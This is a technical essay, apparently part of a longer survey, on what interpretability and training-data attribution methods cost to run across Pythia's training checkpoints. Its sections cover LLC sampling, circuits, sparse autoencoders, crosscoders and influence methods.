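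Preconditioning changes how a chain moves but not the spread of its target distribution. In a direction that has no effect on the loss, only localization limits how far the weights move, so the samples have a standard deviation of 1/√γ. At the commonly used γ = 100, this is 0.1, several times the size of a typical weight in a model like Pythia-1B.

### The challenge from Pythia-1B

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested how far chains move. They used Pythia-1B and a task in which the model must close nested brackets of several types. They first defined a region around each checkpoint where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. Among other conditions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original predictions had to be at most 0.02, and accuracy could change by at most 2 percentage points.

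The team then ran SGLD with the standard settings of a widely used software library on five components and the whole model, at four checkpoints and two step sizes. None of the 48 chains ended inside the region. At the smaller step size, the typical weight had moved by about three times its own size after 160 steps. The noise alone explains this distance, since it moves each weight by about √(η × steps), or 0.04. The LLC estimate was negative in nearly all cases, which is impossible for a true LLC. The chains had in effect trained the model on the bracket text and lowered its loss, so the estimates reflected the benefit of further training.

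Stronger localization kept the chains inside the region, but holding the weights to within about 5% of their typical size required a γ of about 700,000. At that strength, the pull towards the checkpoint overwhelms the gradient of the loss, so the samples show little more than the model's response to random noise of a fixed size.

An earlier sweep by the same team produced 49,588 estimates over training, using much weaker localization and a higher temperature. At the final checkpoint, the whole-model chains raised the loss on closing brackets from 1.4 to 10.6. A model that gave all 50,304 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.8, so the sampler had erased nearly everything the model had learned about predicting closing brackets.

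If every chain ends at roughly the same high loss, the estimate is close to a constant minus the checkpoint's own loss. Across the 154 checkpoints, the whole-model estimate did correlate at about 0.99 with the negative of the loss. A forward pass would have given almost the same curve for a tiny fraction of the compute. The match was looser after step 2,000, so the later estimates were not entirely redundant.

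The estimates for individual components rose over training as a simple classifier got better at reading the distance to the last unclosed bracket from the model's internal state. The two measures remained correlated after controlling for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step, but their changes between neighbouring checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.02. The estimates followed a slow trend and would be a poor way to date when the model learned to track brackets.

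### What remains inside the region

Ji and colleagues also measured the loss only at weight settings inside the region. There, almost all of the LLC estimate came from the Fisher information, which describes how quickly a model's predictions change when its weights move slightly. The Fisher information is a matrix, and its eigenvalues μᵢ give the curvature in different directions. For a purely quadratic loss, the estimate is

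½ Σ *nβ*μᵢ / (*nβ*μᵢ + γ)

Each direction with high curvature adds about 1/2 to the estimated coefficient, and each flat direction adds almost nothing. At the temperatures the team could check, the correction for effects beyond curvature was typically 0.03% of the estimate. Directions in which the loss grows as the fourth power of distance, which distinguish singular learning theory from classical statistics, therefore made almost no difference at this scale.

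The measurements also gave no single value for the LLC. As *nβ* increased relative to γ, the sum kept growing because flatter and flatter directions began to count. It didn't level off because no gap in curvature separated "constrained" directions from "free" ones. A curve measured at one temperature can still show changes over training, but it might look different at another temperature.

If the local estimate is a function of curvature, researchers can calculate it without chains. Ji and colleagues did this for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints, using 128 products of the Fisher matrix with a vector for each component at each checkpoint. A program can calculate such a product without writing out the matrix, using roughly as much arithmetic as two gradients. On 128 strings of 128 tokens, the products take about 31% as much arithmetic as Pythia-1B's training run, compared with 970%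 for the chains in the budget above. However, the team used 64-bit numbers, which an A100 processes at a sixteenth of its half-precision speed, so the calculation could still have taken longer than the training run.

A component's curvature followed its importance only loosely. The team measured importance by zero-ablation, setting each component's output to zero in turn and recording how much the predictions changed. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing it. The correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when they replaced that component's effect with the median effect across all components, so most of the agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model.

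A simpler quantity, the curvature with respect to a single number that scales the component's whole output, worked much better. Its changes had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect. Estimating it takes only a few forward passes, though ablation needs even fewer. Removing every component at every checkpoint takes about 360 million tokens of forward passes on these inputs, or 2 A100-hours at the efficiency of the training run. Sampling each component would take 46,800 A100-hours, which would be a very poor use of compute for a team that already has a task in mind and wants to know which components matter for it.

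The study covers one model and an artificial task that the model gets right only about 60% of the time. Further training on brackets could easily lower the loss, which makes negative estimates more likely than on ordinary text. How far the weights move depends mainly on the step size and the number of steps, so that problem probably also arises on ordinary text. Ji and colleagues did not test the RMSProp version of the sampler. Their results also do not explain away the findings from the small regression model, whose LLC fell while its performance improved, or from the retraining experiments, in which changes to the data based on the samples had the predicted effects.

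The whole-model curve remains the best-justified use of compute on the LLC, because it takes only a few percent of the compute of a long training run and can reveal changes that nobody has tested for. Before paying for all 154 checkpoints, a team can check whether its chains stay close enough to the original model by running them at one early and one late checkpoint and comparing the model's predictions at the end of each chain with the original ones. It also needs to plot the loss beside any LLC estimates it already has. For Pythia-1B, with the chains budgeted above, this check would cost about $7.

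## Circuits and sparse dictionaries at every checkpoint

Some interpretability tools, including ablation, take little compute, while others, including sampling for the LLC, take much more. A researcher with 154 checkpoints has to decide which tools to run on all of them and which to run on only a few.

### What each tool costs

Pythia's 410-million-parameter model took 2,540 A100-hours to train. At the same efficiency, a forward pass over a million tokens takes about 10 seconds on one A100. For a task with 1,000 prompts of 20 tokens each, one pass takes about 0.2 seconds.

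A benchmark score and a linear probe each need one such pass, since fitting the probe's classifier to 1,024 numbers per token adds almost no arithmetic. The same pass also computes the attention patterns, which show how strongly each head draws on each earlier token. Memory limits the use of these patterns on long texts, because the patterns of all 384 heads take up 3.2 GB for a single sequence of 2,048 tokens.

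Ablation takes one pass for each component removed. With 384 heads and 24 MLPs, that makes 408 passes.

Circuit discovery looks for a small part of the network that is enough to do the task. It scores edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component's input. This model has about 231,000 edges, counting the three inputs of each attention head separately. Testing them one at a time takes 231,000 passes. Attribution methods instead estimate the effect of each edge from gradients:

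effect of edge *u* → *v* ≈ (*a*′ᵤ − *a*ᵤ) · ∂*L*/∂(input of *v*)

Here *a*ᵤ is the output of component *u* on the normal prompt, *a*′ᵤ is its output on an altered prompt with a different answer, and *L* measures task performance. One backward pass gives the gradient for every *v*, and so a score for every edge. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Using five points and about 14 trial runs to find the smallest circuit that works takes roughly as much compute as 31 forward passes.

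A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation *x* as a sum of a few learned directions *d*ᵢ, called features:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)  and  *x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Training minimizes ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ. The second term penalizes active features, so most features stay at zero. The table assumes 32,768 features and 300 million training tokens.

| Tool, on the 410-million model | GPU time per checkpoint | A100-hours for all 154 | Cost at 2026 rate |
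|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, linear probe or attention patterns | 0.2 seconds | 0.01 | $0.01 |
| Circuit discovery by attribution | 6 seconds | 0.3 | $0.44 |
| Ablation of every component | 83 seconds | 3.5 | $5.80 |
| New sparse autoencoder, one early layer | 31 minutes | 80 | $131 |
| New sparse autoencoder, all 24 layers | 10.6 hours | 1,630 | $2,700 |
| Circuit discovery, one edge at a time | 13 hours | 2,010 | $3,300 |

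These estimates are low because short prompts and small batches use a GPU less efficiently than training does. Downloading a checkpoint takes about 7 seconds on a gigabit connection, which is longer than the measurements in the first two rows take.

Every analysis in the table down to the single-layer autoencoder takes little enough compute to run at all 154 checkpoints. The analyses in the last two rows take 64% and 79% as much compute as the training run. Testing edges one at a time takes more compute relative to training as models grow, because larger models have more edges. The 2.8-billion-parameter model has about 1.6 million, so the same test at every checkpoint would take as much compute as five training runs.

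### Circuits from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

A circuit found in a finished model might not survive further training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used EAP-IG to find circuits at all 154 checkpoints of six Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. To save compute, they didn't look for circuits in the two largest Pythia models, but they tested how well those models performed the tasks.

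The four tasks were simple enough for small models, and each had 70 or 200 prompts. In one task, the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the correct next word is "Mary". In the altered prompt, Mary gives the drink. For each task and checkpoint, the team searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

In the "John and Mary" task, some attention heads detect the repeated name, others use that signal to steer attention away from it, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of every size that learned the task. That range, about step 950 to step 3,800, contains only three public checkpoints, so the agreement between sizes is fairly coarse.

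Individual heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion, although the model could still solve the task. To test whether the model's method of solving the task had also changed, the team divided the effect of disabling the known heads at each stage of the circuit by the effect of disabling every head that could influence that stage. The ratio stayed above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output and generally above 50% for the earlier stages, and it did not shift suddenly when heads swapped roles.

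This is good evidence that the model keeps using the same method after the heads that carry it out change, at least for one easy task. But the team applied the test only after all the expected types of head had appeared, so it can't show whether the model used a different method earlier. The test also takes more work than attribution, and for models above 160 million parameters the team ran it on only about a third of the checkpoints.

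The measured date at which name movers appear may also be too late. The score that identifies them passes a head's output through the readout, which He and colleagues point out is still changing early in training. A head could therefore be copying the right name before the readout can decode it.

The experiments ran over two months on eight A40 GPUs. The team put the compute used at no more than a month on all eight, or about 5,800 A40-hours, and estimated that a quarter of the machines' capacity would have been enough. Nvidia rates the A40 at about half the speed of the A100, so a quarter of that upper bound is roughly 700 A100-hours. Training one model of each of the six sizes took 30,270 A100-hours.

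### Two attention heads and the word "lamb"

*Start Making Sense(s)* is a narrower but deeper study of which attention heads help a model distinguish the meanings of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For 504 pairs of sentences, Rivière and Trott measured the distance between a model's internal representations of the ambiguous word and tested how well these distances predicted human ratings of how related the two meanings are. In the fully trained models, the distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings at 14 million parameters and 52% at 410 million.

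The researchers ran the smaller model at all 154 checkpoints. Its score jumped between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and over the same steps two heads in layer 3 began to attend strongly from "lamb" to the word before it. To test whether these heads caused the jump, the researchers disabled them by setting their query and key weights to zero. This removed about a fifth more of the model's score than disabling control heads in the same layer did. One head mattered more early in training and the other mattered more later, a shift similar to the one in the name-mover circuit.

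They then changed the sentences to find out what the heads respond to. When they put "sort of" between "friendly" and "lamb", only one of the two heads still attended to "friendly". The other attended to whichever word came just before "lamb". Several heads in the larger model still worked after such changes, but disabling them had about a thirtieth of the effect and made no measurable difference in the layer that performed best. The larger model has 384 heads, so others can probably do the same work.

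The nine extra seeds of the 14-million-parameter model showed the jump at similar steps. For the 410-million-parameter model, the paper studied only 20 checkpoints, with none between steps 10,000 and 25,000 or between 25,000 and 50,000, so a handover in one of those gaps would be hard to date. The paper names the hardware, a 2022 Mac laptop and an Nvidia DGX-H200 server, but gives no GPU-hours and no reason for stopping at 20. Compute was probably not the obstacle, because the study used roughly a thousand short sentences, which take well under a second to process at each checkpoint, and the other 134 checkpoints would take about 15 minutes to download.

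### Features that do not line up

An attention head has a fixed place in the network, so researchers can find the same head at the next checkpoint. Sparse autoencoder features have no fixed order. If a researcher trains one autoencoder on the checkpoint from step 10,000 and another on the checkpoint from step 11,000, feature 512 in the first does not correspond to feature 512 in the second. Matching features by similarity is unreliable, because even two autoencoders trained on the same activations with different seeds learn partly different features. When a feature seems to vanish between checkpoints, the second autoencoder may simply have failed to learn it.

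*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAE-Track, which avoids the matching step by starting each autoencoder from the weights of the previous checkpoint's autoencoder. Activations change little between neighbouring checkpoints, so each feature usually keeps its index and needs only a small adjustment.

It also saves most of the compute. For layer 4 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the first autoencoder trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each and the rest on 15 million each. The published schedule uses 57 checkpoints, taking every one up to step 22,000 and every fifth one after that. The total is 1.1 billion tokens, compared with 17.1 billion for 57 separate autoencoders. Under the table's assumptions, that is about 2 A100-hours instead of 30. The paper reports that most experiments ran on a single A100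 but gives no GPU-hours.

Xu and colleagues found features for single tokens, such as "century", even at step 0. These features are little evidence of learning, because an untrained network already gives each token its own random direction. Features for broader concepts formed later. One feature at first responded to "firm" both as an adjective and as a word for a company, but by the end of training it responded only to companies.

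To measure how a feature forms, the team took the 25 tokens in context that activate it most at the final checkpoint and tracked how similar their activations were at earlier ones:

progress at step *t* = average similarity among the 25 − average similarity among random examples

For most concept features this rose gradually. The team chose the 25 examples because they produced a strong response at the end of training, so the curve was likely to end high. The gradual shape is therefore more informative than the rise itself, although averaging over 25 examples could smooth out sudden changes in individual ones.

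Starting each autoencoder from the previous one could also make features look more stable than they are, because each is trained on few tokens and has little opportunity to replace old features. Xu and colleagues checked this by running the chain backwards from the final checkpoint. The progress curves kept the same general shape, so the forward order is unlikely to have produced them. Both chains still tend to preserve existing features, so neither can show how many would have survived in independently trained autoencoders.

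### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A crosscoder solves the numbering problem by learning a single set of features for several checkpoints at once. It reads the activations of the same token at every checkpoint *t* and combines them into one shared strength *z*ᵢ for each feature. Each checkpoint then has its own direction *d*ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ for that feature:

*x̂*⁽ᵗ⁾ = *b*⁽ᵗ⁾ + Σ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾

The length of *d*ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ shows how much the feature contributes at each checkpoint. If it is near zero until step 2,000 and then grows, the feature emerged at about that point. Ge, Shu and colleagues built crosscoders of this kind in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2026) and switched a feature off at any checkpoint where *z*ᵢ times the length of *d*ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ fell below a threshold.

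The drawback of the shared strength is that a feature can't move to unrelated tokens, although its set of tokens can grow or shrink as its direction gets longer or shorter. If a direction in the model changes meaning, the crosscoder has to represent it as one feature that fades and another that appears. SAE-Track can follow such a change under one feature number.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) trained crosscoders on only two or three checkpoints at a time. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions mostly raised the model's loss by less than 0.2, across three seeds and including early checkpoints. The paper also estimated how each feature's effect on a task was divided between the checkpoints. One feature that detects "man" had 52% of its effect after 1 billion tokens, 1% after 4 billion and 46% after 286 billion. Three checkpoints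 are too few to tell whether the feature faded and came back or the model relied on another feature for a while.

According to He and colleagues, Bayazit's team used 400 million tokens to train crosscoders and Ge's team used 800 million, and every token has to pass through every checkpoint. For one early layer of the 410-million-parameter model, a crosscoder over 32 checkpoints with 800 million tokens would take about 44 A100-hours, or $73, under the same assumptions as before. It would have 2.1 billion parameters, five times as many as the model. A crosscoder over all 154 checkpoints would have 10.3 billion parameters and need about 124 GB for its weights and Adam's averages, more than the largest A100 can hold. Adding a checkpoint later means fitting the crosscoder again, whereas SAE-Track can run alongside training.

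### A dictionary of weights, and why it needed new models

In their October 2026 study of the readout, He and colleagues fitted crosscoders to weights instead of activations. The readout has one row of weights per token in the vocabulary, in the same order throughout training. The crosscoder therefore needs only the readout matrix from each of 32 checkpoints, with no text or forward passes. For Pythia-1B, they trained it on 50,304 rows for 300 epochs.

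The paper reports using 4 to 24 GPU-hours for Pythia-160M, up to 12 GPU-hours on an A100 for the whole set of Pythia-1B dictionaries, and 16 to 32 GPU-hours on A100s or H100s for each fit to Pythia-6.9B or OLMo-2-7B. The main dictionaries explained 81% to 92% of the variation in the readout weights while using about 1% to 2% of their features per row.

Measured with these dictionaries, Pythia's readout changes most between step 512 and about step 1,600 at all three model sizes. To test whether this was chance, the team shifted its six measures of change relative to one another in time and looked at how often they lined up as well as in the real data. The Pythia result was unlikely to be chance (*p* between 0.005 and 0.04), but the early peak in OLMo-2-7B was not clearly distinguishable from it (*p* = 0.12).

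These checkpoints are not enough to determine what sets the timing. Pythia's learning-rate warmup ends at step 1,430, inside the window, and the readout learns at the same rate as the other layers in every Pythia run. The early change could come from the end of warmup or from the speed at which the readout learns. Separating the two requires training runs that vary only one of them. Because the change begins so early, starting those runs from a saved checkpoint instead of from scratch would save almost no compute.

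That is why the team trained its four 31-million-parameter models. Multiplying the readout's learning rate by 0.25, 1 and 4 moved the step at which the typical feature peaked from 128 to 64 to 32. Halving the warmup left the peak at step 64. This suggests that the readout's learning rate drives the timing, but the saved checkpoints double in step number over this range, so a smaller shift, such as from 64 to 80, would not have shown up. The readout also holds about 42% of the parameters in these models but only 10% in Pythia-1B, so the result may not carry over.

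The four runs took about 85 A40-hours in total. The team also did a fifth run with a warmup of 5,720 steps but left it out of the comparison. Each run lasted only 4,769 steps, so the fifth never reached the full learning rate.

### Choosing which checkpoints to measure

Analyzing evenly spaced checkpoints wastes most of the compute budget on the later part of training, when the network changes slowly. With logarithmic spacing, each step number is a fixed multiple of the one before. Pythia's public checkpoints allow a series of 20 in which the step number roughly doubles each time: step 0, the ten checkpoints from step 1 to step 512, then 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on to 128,000, and the final step. Researchers can use this series to find the step at which any lasting change occurred to within a factor of about two.

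A second pass can narrow that down. Suppose an ability is absent at step 32,000 and present at step 64,000, with 31 public checkpoints in between. If the ability appears once and stays, repeatedly testing the middle checkpoint of the remaining range locates the change to within 1,000 steps after five tests. The whole search uses 25 checkpoints instead of 154. If the score is noisy or might rise more than once, measuring all 31 is safer.

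The search fails for changes that reverse themselves. If something happens for *w* steps and then disappears, and the checkpoints around it are *g* steps apart, the chance that one of them catches it is

*w* ÷ *g*, when *w* is smaller than *g*

A disturbance that lasts 5,000 steps somewhere between steps 64,000 and 128,000 has an 8% chance of showing up in the series of 20, but it would be certain to show up in the full set of public checkpoints. This is a reason to run the tools that need the least compute at every checkpoint and use their results to choose where to run the more demanding ones. The distance the weights move between neighbouring checkpoints is also useful, since measuring it requires no text. In the Pythia readout, the largest movement came in the intervals ending at step 256 or 512, close to the window found with the dictionaries.

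The choice of checkpoints can affect which kinds of features a study finds, as well as when they appear to emerge. In the main Pythia-1B dictionary, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed. When He and colleagues fitted a dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onward, the share fell to 0.02%, so a researcher who had skipped the earlier checkpoints would have concluded that such features hardly exist.

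Several newer suites make that omission unavoidable because they have too few early checkpoints. He and colleagues rejected TinyLlama, whose first intermediate checkpoint is at step 5,000, and SmolLM3, which has one every 40,000 steps. Even Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. Repeating the first 1,000 steps of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model to fill that gap would take about 18 A100-hours and cost $29.

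## Data attribution: from thousands of retrainings to one run

Checkpoints can show when a circuit or feature formed, but not which texts produced it. To find those texts, data attribution asks how the model's output would change if one training example had been missing. Let *f*(*q*, *w*) be the output of interest, such as the loss on a query sentence *q* for a model with weights *w*, and let *w*(*D*) be the weights that come from training on the dataset *D*. The effect of leaving out example *z* is

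effect of *z* on *q* = *f*(*q*, *w*(*D* without *z*)) − *f*(*q*, *w*(*D*))

Directly measuring how each training sequence affects a model requires one retraining per sequence. A Pythia run has 146 million sequences, so this would take about 75 billion A100-hours, or $120 billion, even for the 70-million-parameter model.

### Seed noise hides single examples

One retraining per example would not be enough either, because a new seed usually changes the output by far more than removing one example does. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, 12,000 times on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 labelled images. For a typical test image, the variance between seeds was 3.43 times the variance due to which half was used for training.

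If the effects of separate images add up, the variance due to which half of the images is used is about a quarter of the sum of all 50,000 squared effects. By a rough calculation, the standard deviation between seeds is then about 200 times the typical effect of a single image. By the earlier formula for comparing two ways of training, 16(σ/δ)², detecting that effect with 80% probability takes about 690,000 runs with the image and 690,000 without it. Fast code can finish a run in 17 seconds on an A100, and at that speed the runs without the image take about 3,200 A100-hours.

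### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, removed many examples at once, so that every run carried information about every image. They trained 300,000 ResNet-9 models, each on a different random half of CIFAR-10, and recorded each model's output on every image. For each image of interest, they then fitted a linear regression that predicts the output from the list of training images in the subset *S*:

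predicted output = *b* + Σ τᵢ, summed over the training images *i* in *S*

The weight τᵢ is the attribution score of training image *i*. A penalty on the size of the scores pushes most of them to zero, on the assumption that each prediction depends on relatively few training images.

On new random subsets, the predicted and actual outputs had a correlation above 0.99. For half of the test images, using the scores to choose and remove fewer than 200 training images (less than 0.4% of the data) was enough to make the model misclassify the test image.

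At 17 seconds each, the 300,000 runs take about 1,400 A100-hours and cost $2,300. The same runs can be used for all 60,000 images in the dataset. Ilyas and colleagues trained about four million models, including 1.5 million on random 10% subsets of CIFAR-10 and others on satellite images. The approach is affordable only because the classifier is tiny. Training the 70-million-parameter Pythia model 300,000 times on half its data would take 77 million A100-hours and cost $125 million.

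### The linear datamodeling score

Any method that scores individual training examples can also predict how a model's output will vary with the subset it is trained on, by summing the scores of the examples in that subset. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) used this to define the linear datamodeling score, now the standard test of such methods. The tester draws *M* random subsets of the training data, trains *R* models with different seeds on each subset and averages their outputs. The score is the rank correlation, across subsets, between the summed attribution scores and the averaged outputs.

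Suppose three training examples have scores of 3, 1 and −2. Adding the scores in each possible pair gives predicted outputs of 4, 1 and −1. If the retrained models' outputs fall in the same order, the method scores 1, however large or small the differences between them.

Park and colleagues trained on 100 subsets, each with half the data, using five seeds per subset. The table shows what those 500 runs would cost for different models, assuming that training on half the data takes half the time.

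| Model | One run on half the data | 500 runs | Cost at 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 17 seconds | 2.4 A100-hours | $4 |
| Pythia, 70 million | 255 A100-hours | 127,500 A100-hours | $209,000 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 1,270 A100-hours | 635,000 A100-hours | $1.0 million |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 36,150 A100-hours | 18 million A100-hours | $30 million |

Researchers therefore run the test on small image classifiers, or on language models fine-tuned on a small dataset. They then apply the same methods to the pretraining of much larger models, where nobody has run the test.

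Even 500 runs leave some seed noise in the averages. If λ is the ratio of seed variance to subset variance, the noise lowers the correlation to

measured correlation = true correlation ÷ √(1 + λ/*R*)

On CIFAR-10, where λ is 3.43, a perfect method would reach only about 0.77 with five seeds per subset and 0.48 with one. Vary and colleagues found much less noise in two fine-tuning tasks, where λ was 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering dataset and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. This is probably because all the fine-tuning runs started from the same pretrained weights.

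They estimated the seed variance from as few as two runs per subset and corrected for it. This reproduced the usual five-seed score just as accurately with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also corrected a second bias, which makes rank correlations too low when there are few subsets. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it. They published the outputs of all 28,000 retrained models, so anyone can test a new attribution method on these three tasks without retraining the models.

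A method with a high score can still miss some effects, because the test adds up individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which the model succeeds only if it is trained on group 1 or 2 and also on group 3 or 4. Removing any single group from the full dataset changes nothing, so all four leave-one-out effects are zero. But removing groups 1 and 2 together makes the model fail. Near-duplicate documents, which are common in web text, could easily behave like this.

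### TracIn: gradients at saved checkpoints

Most attribution methods replace retraining with gradients. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which follows how the loss on the query changes whenever the model trains on a given example. A step on *z* with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇*L*(*z*), which changes the loss on *q* by about −η∇*L*(*q*) · ∇*L*(*z*). Adding this up over every step would be too expensive, so the practical version uses the saved checkpoints *w*ₖ:

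TracIn(*q*, *z*) = Σ ηₖ ∇*L*(*q*, *w*ₖ) · ∇*L*(*z*, *w*ₖ)

A positive value means that training on *z* tended to lower the loss on *q*.

TracIn needs only checkpoints and learning rates, both of which Pythia provides. But scoring every training sequence requires computing a gradient for each one at each checkpoint. For a run that makes a single pass through its data, this takes as much compute per checkpoint as the training itself, so using six checkpoints would take six times the compute of the run. Many studies can avoid this by scoring only a sample of the training text.

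*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) points out that the sum also assumes the model trains on every example once between checkpoints. This assumption suits an image classifier that makes many passes through its data, but Pythia's standard runs train on each sequence at most once. With the published data order, a researcher could instead score each sequence only at the checkpoint nearest to the step where the model trained on it. This would match the run more closely and take one pass instead of six.

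A more serious weakness is that TracIn does not account for what happens after each step. Later training can erase a change or build on it, but TracIn counts the change at full size either way. It also assumes plain gradient steps, whereas language models train with Adam.

### Influence functions: the final model and its curvature

Influence functions take the opposite approach. They use only the final weights and estimate where the lowest point of the loss would move if one example lost its weight:

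influence(*q*, *z*) = ∇*f*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures the loss's curvature in each direction. Its inverse gives more weight to flat directions, where moving the weights changes the loss little. Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the estimated effect of removing *z*.

The Hessian of a 410-million-parameter model would have 1.7 × 10¹⁷ entries, so researchers approximate it. The most common approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately. It builds the layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces about 18 trillion entries to 18 million, plus one correction per weight.

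*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. It checked the estimates against a substitute for retraining, which adjusts the trained model's parameters after one example is made to count more or less in the loss, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original state. Agreement with this substitute shows that the matrix approximation works, but not that the estimates match what a new training run would produce. The influence function formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and training of large language models stops well before that.

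### TRAK: several models and compressed gradients

TRAK tries to predict the average outcome over seeds, so it uses several models, each trained on a random half of the data. For each model, it computes the gradient of every training example and multiplies it by a random matrix, which shortens it to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. It then treats the network as a simple logistic regression on these short vectors φ. The score of training example *i* from one model is

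τᵢ = φ(*q*)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)

Φ is the matrix of all the training vectors, and (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ replaces the inverse Hessian. *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to the right answer for example *i*, so examples the model predicts correctly with near certainty get scores close to zero. TRAK averages the two parts of this formula over the models, then sets the smallest scores to zero.

Park and colleagues reached scores comparable to those of datamodels with less than a hundredth of the compute. For pretraining, compressing the gradients matters as much as reducing the compute. At half precision, full gradients for all the sequences in a run of Pythia's 410-million-parameter model would fill 120 petabytes. Compressing each gradient to a vector of 4,096 numbers would reduce this to 1.2 terabytes per model, and each new query would then take only one new gradient per model.

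### SOURCE: segments between checkpoints

TracIn ignores what later training does to a change, and influence functions assume that training went on until everything settled. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, found a formula that lies between the two. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. Consider a direction with curvature σ and a segment of *K* steps at learning rate η. A change made before the segment shrinks by a factor of e^(−η*K*σ) by its end. A gradient that acts throughout the segment moves the weights in proportion to

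(1 − e^(−η*K*σ)) / σ

This is close to 1/σ in steep directions, as in influence functions, and close to η*K* in flat ones, as in TracIn. The table gives the values for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Curvature σ | TracIn | Influence function | SOURCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 9.5 |

In the flat direction, the influence function overstates the movement tenfold because 100 steps are far too few for the weights to settle.

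Bae and colleagues ran SOURCE with six checkpoints in three segments, which takes six times the compute of influence functions. Averaging the weights within each segment reduces this to three times. SOURCE did better than the other methods on nearly every task, most clearly for models that had not converged or had trained on two datasets in turn. Influence functions did worse than even TracIn on the unconverged models. This is a reason for caution when using them on pretraining, although the models in the test were small and trained for only three passes through their data.

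### MAGIC: differentiating through one run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) predicts how one particular model would have turned out if trained on different data with the same initial parameters and data order, rather than how such training would turn out on average. With every random choice fixed, the model's final output is a deterministic function of the weight given to each training example. MAGIC computes the exact derivative of that function and predicts the effect of removing a set of examples by adding up their derivatives.

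The calculation runs backwards through training, starting with the gradient of the query's output at the final weights. At each step, it loads the model state, optimizer state and batch, works out how the batch's examples affected the result through that step, and passes the gradient back to the previous step. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, saving the state at all 143,000 steps would take 700 TB. *GUILD* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, explains that the algorithm instead saves a few checkpoints and reruns training from the nearest earlier one whenever it needs a state in between.

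The number of saved states grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so this run would need roughly 17 states, or 84 GB. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes EleutherAI's open-source attribution library, which adds an option that recomputes less but saves more states. The number saved is about the square root of the number of steps, which for this run would be 378 states, or 1.9 TB.

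In practice, one query takes three to five times as much compute as the training run. For this Pythia model, that would be 7,600 to 12,700 A100-hours, or $12,500 to $21,000. A query can be an average over many sentences, such as the loss on a whole benchmark, but each query needs its own backward pass through training.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the change in the output. Many standard training setups are not smooth enough. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it often helps to treat the first few hundred steps as fixed and measure only the influence of data in later steps. MAGIC then can't measure the influence of data in the early steps, when Pythia's models change fastest.

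### Sampling, and influence at different stages

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the Hessian by drawing SGLD samples near a checkpoint, as estimates of the local learning coefficient do. The effect of giving *z* slightly more weight is

influence(*q*, *z*) = −Cov(*f*(*q*, *w*), *L*(*z*, *w*))

over the sampled weights *w*. If the loss on *z* and the loss on *q* rise and fall together across the samples, more weight on *z* should lower the loss on *q*. For a purely quadratic loss, this leads back to the usual formula with the inverse Hessian, apart from a constant and the pull towards the checkpoint.

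Each sample needs a forward pass over every text to be scored. With 1,000 samples, scoring all of a run's training text would take about 330 times as much compute as the run itself, so the method suits small collections of text. Each forward pass gives the loss on every token, so scoring individual tokens needs no extra passes. If the sampler's chains stray as far as Ji and colleagues' did on Pythia-1B, the influence estimates describe a different model.

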